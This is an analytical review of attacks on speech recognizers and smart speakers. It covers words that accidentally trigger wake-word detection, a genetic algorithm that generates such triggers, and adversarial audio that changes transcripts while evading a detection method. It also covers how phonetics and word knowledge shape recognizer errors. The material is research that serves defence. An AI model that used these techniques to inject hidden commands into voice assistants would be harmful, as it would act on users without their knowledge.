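| Hey Google | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hey Siri | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Hey Cortana | 38 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Cortana | 45 | 13 | 14 | 10 |

Across all nine wake words, the search using the unweighted distance found 56 triggers among 900 candidates. The scale factors raised this to 70, and the phoneme weights raised it to 96. The phoneme weights improved the results for all four Amazon wake words but worsened them for both Microsoft wake words.

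The unweighted distance found 17 triggers for "Computer", whereas 100 words chosen at random would contain only 0.15 on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing phonemes, and the weights added a smaller improvement.

However, the second column leaves out most of the false wakes. The team kept only triggers that some choice of scale factors could place among the closest 500 words, which left 255 of the original 826. The best version of the distance found 38 per cent of these, or about 12 per cent of all 826. Many words that wake a speaker do not closely resemble the wake word by this measure.

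About 5 per cent of the candidates in the dinner-party transcripts (132 of 2,700) woke a speaker. Of these, 57 were two-word sequences, 43 were single words and 32 were three-word sequences. Examples include "my cereal" for "Hey Siri", "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon" and "all acts of" for "Alexa".

The researchers recommend two-word wake phrases because "Hey Cortana" had fewer triggers than "Cortana" alone. But "Echo", the shortest wake word, had fewer triggers than "Hey Cortana", perhaps because fewer common words sound like it.

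### Real words more than one phoneme away

A search for minimal pairs would miss most of these triggers. "Commuter" is "computer" without the P, and "gecko" is "echo" with a G in front, so each is a phonological neighbour of its wake word but not a minimal pair with it. "Election" is three changes away from "Alexa", and "fresh parmesan" is even further from "Amazon".

All the candidates in the dictionary search are real words, or sequences of real words that people said at dinner. For a false wake, the words that people hear have to be real, whereas the experiment by Markert and colleagues required real words in the recognizer's output. The detector only has to accept the spoken words as the wake word. It does not write a transcript in which someone could notice a wrong word.

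An attacker could put an accidental trigger in an ordinary sentence in a video and follow it with a command. Schönherr and colleagues suggest combining accidental triggers with adversarial examples so that listeners would notice neither the wake word nor the command, but they did not test such an attack.

### English, German and Chinese

The team played the same 24 hours of the sitcom *Modern Family* in English and in the German dub, with the Amazon, Google and Apple speakers set to the matching language.

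| Wake word | Triggers in English | Triggers in German |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 9 | 1 |
| Alexa | 6 | 1 |
| Echo | 4 | 3 |
| Amazon | 12 | 13 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 1 | 2 |
| Hey Siri | 1 | 2 |

If "Computer" were equally prone to false wakes in both languages, a split as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests because the split is the most uneven of six comparisons. In the other recordings, "Computer" also had fewer triggers in German, with 7 in five days of television, or 1.4 per day, compared with about 6 per day in English.

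"Amazon" had more false triggers in German than in English, about 12 per day (59 in the same five days) compared with 5. One likely cause is "am Sonntag" (on Sunday), which is common in weather forecasts. German speakers pronounce the "S" of "Sonntag" like an English "z", so "am Sonn-" sounds like "Amazon" without its middle vowel. The German and English programmes were mostly different, so their content could explain part of the gap.

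How often a smart speaker wakes falsely depends on which common phrases in the language sound like its wake word. It also depends on the detector, and Amazon uses a separate model for each language. These results therefore do not show that either language is safer overall.

Households that speak several languages have the same problem. The Mandarin word "dàgē" (big brother) often woke an Echo Dot set to English with the wake word "Echo". The three Chinese smart speakers had only five false triggers between them in 36 hours of Chinese television.

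### Do the triggers work with human voices?

The dictionary search used only synthetic speech. *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant* (Siegert, 2021) tested whether the same words work when people say them, using the 89 phrases that the search had found for Amazon's four wake words. Siegert collected 5,251 usable recordings that 76 volunteers made at home and played each one twice to an Echo Dot.

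Only 150 recordings, or 2.9 per cent, woke the speaker. They covered 35 phrases, including "commuter", "gecko" and "election". Siegert reports this as 46.1 per cent of the phrases, which implies a total of 76 rather than 89, so some phrases may have been dropped from the analysis. Single words generally woke the speaker more often than three-word sequences.

It is unsurprising that the rate was lower than with synthetic speech. The dictionary search selected phrases that had already worked in at least one of ten clear American voices. Most of Siegert's volunteers were not native English speakers, and more than half used a laptop microphone. Amazon may also have updated its wake word models between the two studies.

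Of the 76 volunteers, 54 woke the Echo Dot at least once, some as many as eight times. Siegert compared volunteers with no false wakes, one or two, and three or more. Recording quality, age, sex, native language and speaking speed did not explain the differences.

Intonation seemed to affect whether a word woke the speaker. The pitch of the voice tended to rise in recordings of "collects" that woke it and to fall in those that did not. For "gecko", pitch varied more in the recordings that worked. Siegert had expected the opposite, because people supposedly speak to machines in a flatter voice.

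The evidence for this is weak. The spread in pitch range did not rise steadily with the number of false wakes. It was 70 Hz for volunteers with none, 120 Hz for those with one or two, and 100 Hz for those with three or more. The middle group also had nearly twice as many women as men, which could affect its pitch measurements. Siegert reports no significance test and calls for a more controlled study.

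### Generating words with FakeWake

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *FakeWake*, used a genetic algorithm to generate new triggers instead of searching for existing words. The algorithm improves a set of candidates over many generations, starting with the wake word, similar words and random strings. It plays each candidate to the speaker ten times, then keeps a candidate unless another one both wakes the speaker more often and sounds less like the wake word. It creates the next generation by changing the survivors and combining parts of them.

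The algorithm changes letters in English words. In Chinese words, it changes the opening consonant, the rest of the syllable and the tone. In less than four hours, it found 965 false triggers for eight smart speakers, 388 for the four English ones and 577 for the four Chinese ones.

This is much faster than playing 13 days of recordings, but the two results are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues placed the loudspeaker only 20 centimetres from the device and counted words even if they woke it only once in ten attempts. Most of their English examples are also invented spellings, such as "ileksar" for "Alexa", while Schönherr and colleagues found words people actually use.

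Thirty-three volunteers rated how different the generated words sounded from the wake word, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very different). The least similar words averaged above 3 for most smart speakers, but only about 3 for the Amazon Echo. The volunteers also tended to find the less similar words less common in daily life, so these words might attract attention in a conversation or video.

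### The sounds a detector relies on

Chen and colleagues could not look inside the commercial detectors, so they trained a simpler model to predict which words would wake each smart speaker. For most speakers, the model was right more than 90 per cent of the time. They then calculated how much each sound contributed to the predictions.

A few sounds had most of the influence. For "Alexa", the most important were the /k/ and /s/ that the letter "x" stands for. This fits several of the triggers from television and the dinner parties, such as "we like some privacy" and "unlike some", in which a word ending in /k/ comes before one starting with /s/. But "a letter" has neither sound and still passed both of Alexa's checks.

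Alibaba's AliGenie speaker relied heavily on the "ian" in its wake phrase, "tiān māo jīng líng", and had the most generated triggers, 322. Chen and colleagues conclude that a detector that relies on fewer sounds is easier to fool, because more of the word can change. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they tested only eight speakers, with several different detectors.

The study that used a genetic algorithm found, unlike the dictionary search, that edit distance was a poor guide to which words would wake a speaker. This is partly because the algorithm is designed to favour words that sound different from the wake word, so it produces many triggers at edit distances that a dictionary search would not cover.

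### Retraining a detector

Chen and colleagues also tested whether examples of false wakes could improve a detector. They trained an open-source program, Precise, to recognize five wake words, found words that it wrongly accepted, and trained it again with these words as counterexamples. They then tested it on 49,822 other words:

| Wake word | Words wrongly accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
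| Alexa | 22.89% | 0.25% |
| Athena | 17.67% | 1.18% |
| Hi Xiaowen | 11.65% | 0.20% |
| Computer | 10.04% | 0.02% |
| Hi Mia | 5.62% | 0.00% |

The retrained detectors did not miss the real wake words any more often, so a higher threshold alone does not explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that words a detector only narrowly accepts are especially useful for training it to distinguish the wake word from other words.

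But the detectors were weak before retraining. The one for "Alexa" was trained on only 296 recordings of the wake word and 399 others, and it triggered on more than 11,000 of the test words. In the dictionary search, a similar number of words produced only 826 triggers across all the commercial speakers. Manufacturers already train on far more speech, so the same method would probably help them less. The words for retraining and testing also came from the same text-to-speech library, so the detectors may have improved less for human voices.

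## Which speech sounds fail most easily when attacked

Chen and colleagues found that wake word detectors depend on a few sounds, such as the /k/ and /s/ in "Alexa", more than on the rest. Two other groups have looked for similar weak points in full recognizers. One found that vowels are the easiest sounds to attack, while the other found that phrases rich in vowels resist attack best. These results seem to conflict, but the two groups measured very different things. An attack on "can" has to turn one phoneme into a particular other phoneme, and neither group tested which phonemes are easiest to change in this way.

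### How the sounds differ in a recording

When someone says a vowel, the tongue and jaw divide the vocal tract into two resonating chambers. These make some frequencies, called formants, much stronger than the others, and the relation between the formants determines which vowel people hear. In a typical man's voice, the two lowest formants of AA, the vowel of "con", are near 700 and 1,100 Hz. AE, the vowel of "can", has a similar first formant but a second one near 1,700 Hz. In a diphthong, the formants change during the vowel. The vowels of "Frau" and "frei" start alike, but the second formant then falls in "Frau" and rises in "frei".

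Consonants leave other kinds of traces. The table uses the classes that Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues describe in *Hear “No Evil”, See “Kenansville”*.

| Class | How speakers make it | Trace in the recording | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fricative | They force air through a narrow gap | Noise across a wide range of high frequencies, mostly above 1,000 Hz | sea, thin |
| Stop | They block the air, then release it | A short silence, then a sudden burst | bee, tea |
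| Affricate | They join a stop to a fricative | Much like a fricative | chase, joke |
| Nasal | They send air through the nose | A weaker sound at lower frequencies | noon, mom |
| Glide | They move from one sound to the next | Much like a vowel | lay, yes |

Two consonants of the same class can differ only slightly. The /d/ of "dime" and the /t/ of "time" are both stops made with the tongue in the same place, and differ mainly in how soon the voice starts after the burst. Listeners also identify a stop partly from the vowel next to it, because the formants shift as the mouth moves from one sound to the other. Damaging a vowel can therefore also remove information about neighbouring sounds.

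Many recognizers filter out high frequencies before they analyse a recording, since most of the sound in speech lies between 300 and 3,000 Hz. The filtering affects vowels little, but it can remove much of the noise that distinguishes one fricative from another.

### Removing the weak parts of a sound

Abdullah and colleagues suspected that recognizers rely on parts of speech that people barely notice. Their black-box, untargeted attack splits a recording into components, discards the weakest and rebuilds the sound from the rest. It searches for the smallest amount it can discard and still change the transcript.

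They split the sound using either the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which describes it as a sum of pure tones at fixed frequencies, or singular spectrum analysis (SSA), which derives components from the recording itself. Each SSA component can contain many frequencies.

The team attacked six speech recognizers: two from Google (one for clean speech and one for phone calls), Facebook's Wit, open-source versions of Deep Speech and Deep Speech 2, and CMU Sphinx, an older design that makes little use of deep learning. They also attacked a Microsoft system that identifies speakers rather than words.

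For attacks on whole words, they used recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. They report results for five of the recognizers, and each eventually got at least 85 per cent of the words wrong. They judged these recordings still intelligible because the distortion was no greater than an older mobile phone network adds to a call. Random noise was much less effective. In an earlier version of the paper, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) report that white noise fooled Google's recognizer on only 35 of 100 recordings, although it reduced the sound quality almost to the bottom of the standard scale for telephone calls.

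The single-phoneme attacks used 240 recordings from TIMIT, in which 24 speakers from four American dialect regions each read ten sentences. Each attack altered one phoneme and left the rest of the sentence untouched. About 7,600 phonemes were attacked in all.

### Vowels failed most often, with one kind of damage

Abdullah and colleagues report that, in every recognizer they tested, DFT attacks caused errors more often on vowels than on other phonemes. Attacks on vowels also changed the transcript with less distortion.

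It is hard to tell how large the difference between vowels and consonants is, because the paper has a bar for each phoneme but no overall rate for either group. It also says lower bars mean more errors, although the axis is labeled "attack success". In the chart for Google's clean-speech recognizer, eight of the ten phonemes at one end are vowels and all ten at the other end are consonants. The chart for Wit separates the two groups less clearly, with nine consonants, including /b/ and the "ch" of "chase", ahead of the first vowel.

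With SSA, all phonemes were about equally vulnerable. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that this is because many recognizers use the DFT to compute acoustic features. Removing DFT components directly changes what these recognizers measure, while removing an SSA component may leave some of every frequency in place. The DFT result therefore shows how vowels respond to losing their weak frequencies, and other kinds of damage may affect vowels no more than consonants.

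Abdullah and colleagues suggest that the DFT attack affects vowels more because recognizers learn vowel formant patterns too rigidly. They attribute this to vowels being very common and having highly structured formants. They did not test this explanation, and the part about frequency is doubtful because consonants outnumber vowels in running English speech.

A simpler explanation could be the way the attack selects components. Suppose a vowel has components of strength 100, 60, 5, 4 and 3, while a fricative, whose energy is spread more evenly, has 30, 28, 27, 26 and 25. A cut-off at a tenth of the strongest component removes three of the vowel's five components and none of the fricative's. The vowel would then seem to need a lower cut-off only because more of its components are weak compared with its formants. Abdullah and colleagues did set the cut-off relative to the strongest component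 in a test of defences, but do not make clear whether they did so here.

Length could matter too. Vowels usually last longer than stops, so altering a whole vowel changes more of the recording. In another experiment, Abdullah and colleagues altered a stretch of the same length whichever phoneme they attacked, and found no relation between the type of phoneme and the harm to the sentence. That result fits this idea, but it is not a direct test because the experiment measured changes to the whole transcript.

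### Errors in the rest of the sentence

Altering one phoneme often changed more than one word. Abdullah and colleagues give these examples, in which the attacked sound is in bold:

| Recognizer | Sentence | Transcript after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The emperor had a mean **t**emper | syempre Hanuman Temple |
| Google | Then the ch**o**reographer must arbitrate | Democrat ographer must arbitrate |
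| Wit | She had your dark suit in **g**reasy wash water all year | nope |
| Wit | Masquerade parties tax one'**s** imagination | stop |

To measure the damage, they compared the original and new transcripts with cosine similarity. This treats each transcript as a list of word counts, x and y, and calculates

cos(x, y) = x · y / (|x| · |y|)

The result is 1 if both transcripts have the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. In the "choreographer" example, the original has five different words, the new transcript has four, and they share two, so the similarity is 2 / (√5 · √4) = 0.45.

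| Recognizer | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Google, clean speech | 0.78 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.70 |
| Deep Speech | 0.40 |
| Wit | 0.36 |

Abdullah and colleagues take these figures to mean that Google gets two words wrong in a ten-word sentence and Wit gets seven. The conversion is rough, because cosine similarity is not a percentage of correct words and ignores word order.

They say the errors spread to the words after the attacked one because a recognizer uses the words it has already transcribed to predict the next. Their examples also show errors in words before the attacked one. The attacked /t/ is in "temper", the last word of its sentence, but Google also got "The emperor had a mean" wrong. In the "choreographer" sentence, the two words after the attack were transcribed correctly, but "then the" before it was not. This is possible because a decoder compares whole transcripts, so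 a change near the end can make a different beginning more probable.

The "temper" example also shows that attacking one phoneme can change a different one in the transcript. Google's transcript ends in "Temple", which still starts with /t/. The success rates for single phonemes therefore measure how often damaging a phoneme led to an error, but not whether that phoneme was replaced or what replaced it.

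The paper gives the average phoneme length as 31 milliseconds, and the attack in this experiment altered a stretch of that length. That average seems too low, because TIMIT sentences last about three seconds and these recordings had about 32 phonemes each, or nearly 100 milliseconds per phoneme, including pauses. The attack may therefore have altered only part of many phonemes, which makes the damage to the transcripts more striking.

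Recognizers can also withstand heavy damage to a single sound. In a cruder test, Abdullah and colleagues replaced a whole phoneme with an abrupt, clearly audible spike, which caused Google's recognizer to make errors in only 43 per cent of attempts.

They also ran pairs of original and altered recordings through Deep Speech 2 and measured how much each layer's output changed, to see where in the network the altered words had the most effect. The change was greatest in the early layers, which pick out acoustic features, and shrank in the recurrent layers. Context from neighbouring frames seems to have corrected some of the damage, but not enough to prevent transcription errors.

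### What listeners heard

Abdullah and colleagues also tested whether people could still understand the altered speech. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and played them a recorded conversation of about a minute over the phone, with some parts altered. The participants, who did not know about the alterations, wrote down what they heard, and 61 provided usable results.

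Listeners transcribed the unaltered speech correctly 98 per cent of the time and the altered speech 90 per cent. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.024. The researchers had set their significance threshold at 0.01 before the study, so they report no significant difference and conclude that the attack does not hinder understanding.

This conclusion is too strong. The difference would be significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value above the threshold also does not show that two conditions are equal, especially when errors rose from about one in fifty to one in ten. All 61 participants correctly transcribed the female speaker's altered speech, but only 56 correctly transcribed the male speaker's.

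Still, people did far better than the recognizers. One altered sentence, "How's work going?", became "posmothdro" in the automatic transcript.

The study altered whole words, so it is only indirect evidence about single-phoneme changes. Smaller changes are probably easier to miss, and listeners can often fill in a damaged sound from the words around it. In a minimal pair, though, the damaged sound may be the only clue to which word was said. If an attack blurred the vowel of "can" on its own, a listener might be unsure of the word too.

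### From "no evil" to "Kenansville"

The paper's title comes from an attack that made a recognizer transcribe "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida. "No evil" has six phonemes and "Kenansville" has nine. Only /n/, /v/ and /l/ match in order, so the phoneme edit distance is 6, compared with 1 for changing "can" to "con".

Abdullah and colleagues removed information from the audio without choosing what the recognizer would output, and it returned "Kenansville" as the text that best fitted what was left. Removing weak frequencies from the vowel of "can" does not move its second formant down towards that of "con", so "con" is only one of many possible results, along with "Ken", a longer phrase or nothing at all. The team found that recognizers often returned no text when they removed more of the sound, although the researchers could still understand the words.

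Markert and colleagues, by contrast, chose each wrong word in advance, but their method needs access to the recognizer's network. The Kenansville attack doesn't let the attacker choose the wrong word, but it works on recognizers whose design the attacker does not know. It also withstands some conditions that destroy computed noise. Many of the altered recordings still fooled the recognizers after a call over a mobile phone network.

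The two kinds of attack also leave different evidence. One method of detecting adversarial examples transcribes the first half of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. An adversarial signal computed for the whole recording tends to stop working when the recording is cut in half, so the transcripts disagree. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method's reported score was 0.936 for the attacks it was originally tested on. Against the Kenansville attack, it scored 0.527. This is probably because removing components damages each part of the recording separately, so the first half produces much the same wrong text with or without the second.

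### Fricatives, stops and the speaker's identity

Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about vowels, but they studied whether an attack that changes the transcript also makes the voice sound like someone else's to a computer. They describe fricatives, affricates and the contrast between voiced and voiceless stops as unstable, and vowel-rich phrases as robust.

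The researchers took one recording from each of 109 English speakers and used Carlini and Wagner's method to make DeepSpeech transcribe it as each of 16 target phrases. The phrases range from "yes" to long sentences with many unusual consonants. The researchers then gave the original and altered recordings to two programs that recognize speakers, ECAPA-TDNN and one based on ResNet. Each program turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and two recordings of the same person should give similar lists.

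The match rate in the table is the share of altered recordings that a program still attributed to the right speaker, with its cut-off set to accept only one in 1,000 pairs of different speakers. The last column gives d′, which measures how well ECAPA separates matching from non-matching voices:

d′ = (μ_same − μ_different) / √(½ (σ²_same + σ²_different))

Here μ is the average similarity and σ² its variance, for pairs from the same speaker and from different speakers. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.1 and both standard deviations are 0.1, d′ is 7. A lower value means that the two groups overlap more. The paper reports these figures for ten of the 16 phrases, sorted here by length:

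| Target phrase | Characters | Speakers | Match rate, ECAPA | Match rate, ResNet | d′, ECAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3 | 109 | 100% | 100% | 9.68 |
| open the door | 13 | 109 | 100% | 100% | 9.11 |
| do go big bag dig | 17 | 109 | 100% | 100% | 8.44 |
| call emergency services | 23 | 109 | 97.3% | 98.2% | 5.59 |
| shhh she sees the sea fish | 26 | 109 | 99.1% | 100% | 7.46 |
| glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf | 34 | 95 | 84.2% | 95.8% | 4.75 |
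| pack my box with five dozen liquor jugs | 39 | 95 | 86.3% | 94.7% | 4.63 |
| the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog | 44 | 109 | 90.8% | 98.2% | 4.80 |
| just before twilight the wizard quickly jabbed … | 108 | 81 | 44.4% | 71.6% | 3.07 |
| quantum driven flux engines jam beneath … | 123 | 47 | 68.1% | 74.5% | 3.10 |

The length of the target phrase explains most of the pattern. The rank correlation between the number of characters and d′ is −0.94, where −1 would mean that every longer phrase had a lower d′. Longer targets need louder noise, as Carlini and Wagner found, and louder noise hides more of the voice. Dar and colleagues also report that speaker recognition got worse as the noise increased, and they name both length and the type of sound as factors.

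The phrases that should best show the effect of particular sounds do not support Dar and colleagues' conclusion. "Shhh she sees the sea fish" is full of fricatives, but both programs recognized nearly every speaker, and its d′ is well above that of the slightly shorter "call emergency services". Every consonant in "Do go big bag dig" is a voiced stop, and its match rate is 100 per cent. Dar and colleagues cite this phrase and "two tall teachers talk to Tim" as evidence that stop contrasts blur, but the second phrase is not in their table.

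Their evidence for vowels is no stronger. One of the two phrases they call vowel-rich, "open the door", has four vowels and six consonants by their own count. It is also the second shortest in the table, so its length could explain its good result. The other, "I whisper while walking wildly", is also missing from the table.

The long phrases are harder to compare with the rest because fewer speakers remain, and those speakers may not be typical. Only 47 of the 109 speakers remain for the longest phrase, and the paper does not explain why the others are missing. Their recordings may have been too short for so many letters, or the attack may have failed for some other reason.

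### No counts of which sounds changed

Dar and colleagues also claim that the attack exploits regular confusions between phonemes, such as the substitution of consonants and the centralization of vowels, in which a vowel moves towards the indistinct sound at the start of "about". Showing this would require either a count of how often each phoneme turned into each other one or measurements of the formants before and after the attack, and the paper has neither. "Vowel centralization" appears in its table only in the description of one long target phrase.

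Another problem with using target phrases as evidence is that the speakers never said them. When Dar and colleagues call a phrase rich in fricatives, they are describing the text that DeepSpeech was made to write. Each speaker's recording was the same for every target, so the comparison does not test the effect of the sounds in the recording itself.

The two studies therefore differ in nearly every respect that matters here:

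| | Abdullah and colleagues | Dar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the recording | Weak components removed from one phoneme | Noise added to make DeepSpeech write a chosen phrase |
| Sounds that they classify | The phoneme in the recording | The phonemes in the target phrase |
| Result that they measure | An error in the transcript | Whether a program still recognizes the speaker |
| Unit of comparison | Single phonemes | Whole phrases of different lengths |

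A vowel can be easy to damage and still reveal a lot about who is speaking, so both findings could be true. The evidence that vowels are a weak point in transcription is better, because Abdullah and colleagues tested thousands of individual phonemes on several recognizers. It also agrees with the errors Alexa made on unaltered speech, most of which involved vowels, although that sample was tiny.

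To find out whether "can" is easier to turn into "con" than "pat" is into "bat", researchers would need to run targeted attacks on many minimal pairs matched for length, word frequency and number of letters changed. They would then compare how much noise it took to change each class of phoneme. Markert and colleagues did not publish their results by phoneme class.

### Attacks built from phoneme-length sounds

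Some attacks have "phoneme" in their name or description but don't replace one phoneme with another. In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) add short clips of speech to a spoken command. They call the clips phonemes but cut them from recordings at random, so a clip can contain part of a sound or several sounds. Their black-box attack worked on speech services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. When they tried to cause any transcription error, "down" became "town", "done" and "dine", each one phoneme away, but also "south" and "drive". "Down" to "dine" swaps the same two diphthongs as "Frau" to "frei", though the method doesn't require this. They also list "write" as an error for "right", which sounds the same. When they tried to produce a specific wrong text, such as "turn left" for "turn right", they succeeded only 68 per cent of the time.

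*Phonemic Adversarial Attack against Audio Recognition in Real World* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents the phonemic adversarial attack (PAT), which computes a single noise about as long as a phoneme and repeats it throughout a recording. The noise is meant to disrupt any speech, and the attacker does not choose the resulting words. The attack succeeded on 87 per cent of recordings with Deep Speech 2, the recognizer used to compute the noise, but on only 9 per cent with another recognizer, Wav2Vec. Wang and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to patterns that all speech shares. If that were the main reason, the noise should have worked much better on Wav2Vec, which has to recognize the same phonemes.

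## How knowledge of real words shifts a recognizer's choice of sound

When a speech sound is halfway between two phonemes, people tend to hear whichever one makes a real word. The psychologist William Ganong demonstrated this in 1980 with sounds between /d/ and /t/. An experimenter can gradually turn one into the other by changing how soon the voice starts. Before "-ash", Ganong's listeners tended to hear an ambiguous sound as /d/, because "dash" is a word and "tash" was not one they knew. Before "-ask", they tended to hear it as /t/, as in "task". *Phonetic categorization in phonological lexical neighborhoods*, a more recent study of how similar-sounding words affect such choices, treats the effect as well established.

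Psychologists disagree about how knowledge of real words shifts a listener's choice of sound. It might change how people process the sound itself, or only help them decide afterwards what they heard. Burton, Baum and Blumstein (1989), in *Lexical effects on the phonetic categorization of speech*, found the shift only in listeners' slowest responses, which favours the second explanation. *Lexical Feedback in the Time-Invariant String Kernel (TISK) Model* describes simulations of the first explanation, using a computer model of word recognition that can run with or without feedback from words to sounds.

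DeepSpeech applies knowledge of words through a separate language model that works on the network's output, while newer recognizers learn about words inside the network. In both cases, a preference for real words does not help the recognizer choose between "can" and "con", since both are real words.

### Ambiguous sounds in a neural network

de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, gave ambiguous sounds to Wav2Vec2, a network from Facebook. Wav2Vec2 first learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting stretches hidden from it. Developers then train it on transcribed speech to output letters, using CTC. The base version has seven layers that turn sound into frames, followed by 12 Transformer layers, in which each frame can draw on every other frame. It has no separate language model.

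In one experiment, two synthetic voices were used to change /l/ into /r/ in 11 steps, with the changing sound placed after different consonants. English words can start with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". A network that has learned this should favour /r/ after /t/ and /l/ after /s/.

Wav2Vec2 could transcribe the same sound as L or R depending on the consonant before it. It switched from L to R at step 5 with no preceding consonant, at step 4 after /t/, and at step 6 after /s/.

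To find where in the network this happens, they compared its internal response to each ambiguous sound X with its responses to a clear /l/ and a clear /r/:

sim(X, R) = 1 − D(X, R) / (D(X, R) + D(X, L))

Similarity is calculated from the cosine distances between the network's responses to different sounds. If the response to a sound is 0.2 from the response to a clear /r/ and 0.3 from the response to a clear /l/, its similarity to /r/ is 1 − 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. By this measure, the preference was absent in the first Transformer layer and appeared around the fourth. A weaker preference appeared in a network trained on speech without transcripts, but not in an untrained network or one trained on sounds other than speech. Wav2Vec2 can apparently learn which sounds go together from speech recordings alone.

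All the syllables were non-words, such as "trih" and "slih", so this is not quite Ganong's effect. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema suggest testing knowledge of words next. The test also used only two voices, which is very few because a network always responds to the same file in the same way, so only new recordings can add evidence. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) addresses this problem in a similar test on Mandarin tones, with around 13,700 series of sounds made from the speech of 40 people.

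### The same change in non-words and real words

The best evidence on word knowledge comes from *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024), which used clearly pronounced phonemes that were wrong for the intended word. For example, English speakers often say "cleam pan" for "clean pan" because their lips are already closing for the /p/, and listeners usually still hear "clean". The change from /n/ to /m/ is a same-class substitution made by the speaker rather than an attacker, and the recognizer has to undo it to recover the intended word.

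In the first experiment, the change always produced a supposed non-word. A speaker read 16 such words before a sound that would naturally cause the change, as in "cleam pan", and before one that would not, as in "cleam spoon". With three sentences for each combination, this gave 48 recordings of each kind. Wav2Vec2 restored the original consonant in 40 per cent of the recordings where the next sound gave no reason for the change, and in more of those where it did. The results varied a lot from word to word:

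| Spoken | Does the next sound explain the change? | Transcripts of the changed word |
|---|---|---|
| cleam pan | Yes | clean, clean, clean |
| cleam spoon | No | clean, clean, clean |
| leam back | Yes | lean, lean, lean |
| leam shape | No | leam, leams, leam |
| greak cruise | Yes | great, great, great |
| greak match | No | greak, great, greak |
| tam belt | Yes | tam, tam, tam |

"Tam" may have survived because it is a real, though rare, word for a Scottish cap. Familiar word pairs explain only part of the pattern. Wav2Vec2 restored "mad brother" from "mab brother" although the pair never occurs in its transcribed training data, where "great match" occurs about 40 times.

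Wav2Vec2 sometimes replaced a non-word with the wrong real word. For example, it transcribed "wep pants", an altered form of "wet pants", as "wept pants". An attack that produces a non-word could therefore still cause a plausible error, but not one that the attacker chose.

The second experiment used consonant changes that produce another real word. In "I think a quick rum picks you up", the speaker could mean "rum", or "run" with its last consonant changed by the /p/ of "picks". Wav2Vec2 restored the original consonant much less often than in the first experiment and mostly transcribed the word as pronounced.

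A third experiment preceded the test sentence with one that made "run" more likely, "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity." The added sentence made no difference; the average probability of the original consonant was 0.14 with it and 0.17 without it. In an earlier study with the same sentences, people did consider "run" when the context favoured it.

The first two experiments differed in their words and speakers as well as in word status. Pouw and colleagues repeated all three experiments with another speaker and got very similar results, so the speaker is unlikely to be the cause, but the choice of words could still matter.

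They also trained simple classifiers to tell from the network's internal values whether it was representing /n/ or /m/. When Wav2Vec2 restored an /n/, its early and middle layers still represented /m/, and only the later ones shifted to /n/. When it did not restore the consonant, every layer represented /m/.

The first sound of the next word could be enough to cause the shift. Wav2Vec2 transcribed "thim packet" as "thin packet" but left "thim leaflet" unchanged. Copying parts of its internal response to the /p/ of "packet" into its processing of "leaflet" changed "thim" to "thin". This worked in layers 1 to 5. If one neighbouring phoneme can determine how a consonant is transcribed, an attacker might be able to change a word with noise that falls mostly on the word after it, though this was not tested in this study.

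### Which wrong words survive a language model

Wav2Vec2 did not use the helpful sentence, but a separate language model would. The choice of sound would then depend on how well the attacker's word fits the sentence, as well as on whether the word is real.

Suppose that someone says "he dropped the can" and an attacker's noise makes the network give another word 20 times the probability of "can". With DeepSpeech's scoring rule and a weight of 0.5 for the language model, the target's lead over "can" is

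ln 20 − 0.5 · ln(P_lm(can) / P_lm(target))

The language-model ratios below are invented:

| Target | "Can" is more probable by a factor of | Target's lead | Transcript | Acoustic advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cap | 2 | 3.00 − 0.35 = 2.65 | cap | 1.4 times |
| con | 500 | 3.00 − 3.11 = −0.11 | can | 22 times |
| cag (non-word) | 10,000,000 | 3.00 − 8.06 = −5.06 | can | 3,162 times |

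All three targets differ from "can" by one phoneme and pass the class rule. The language model easily corrects the non-word to "can", but it only just corrects "con", a real word that does not fit the sentence. It cannot correct "cap", because people drop caps about as often as cans. A stronger language model would not help much, since the sentence is good English with either word.

### Knowledge of wording inside the network

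*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) divides newer recognizers into three generations by how they use language models. The table also includes the older design, which has a separate language model.

| Design | Examples | Source of its knowledge of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a separate language model | DeepSpeech, Kaldi | Text, which the decoder uses alongside the sound |
| Network alone | Wav2Vec2 | The recordings and transcripts it trained on |
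| Network with a decoder that learns wording | Whisper | 680,000 hours of transcribed speech |
| Network feeding a large language model | Qwen3-ASR, Granite-Speech | The text that the language model trained on, plus speech |

Whisper, from OpenAI, writes its transcript in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It predicts each token from the recording x and all the tokens before it:

p(l | x) = p(l₁ | x) · p(l₂ | l₁, x) · p(l₃ | l₁, l₂, x) · …

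In Whisper, unlike in CTC, each prediction depends on the ones before it, so half-changed words such as "frai" are less likely. But an error can also spread, because Whisper predicts later words from a wrong word as if it were right.

In a brief preliminary test, Pouw and colleagues found that Whisper restored changed consonants more often than Wav2Vec2 did, but the preceding sentence still had no effect. A decoder trained to predict text does not necessarily use the previous sentence to choose between similar words.

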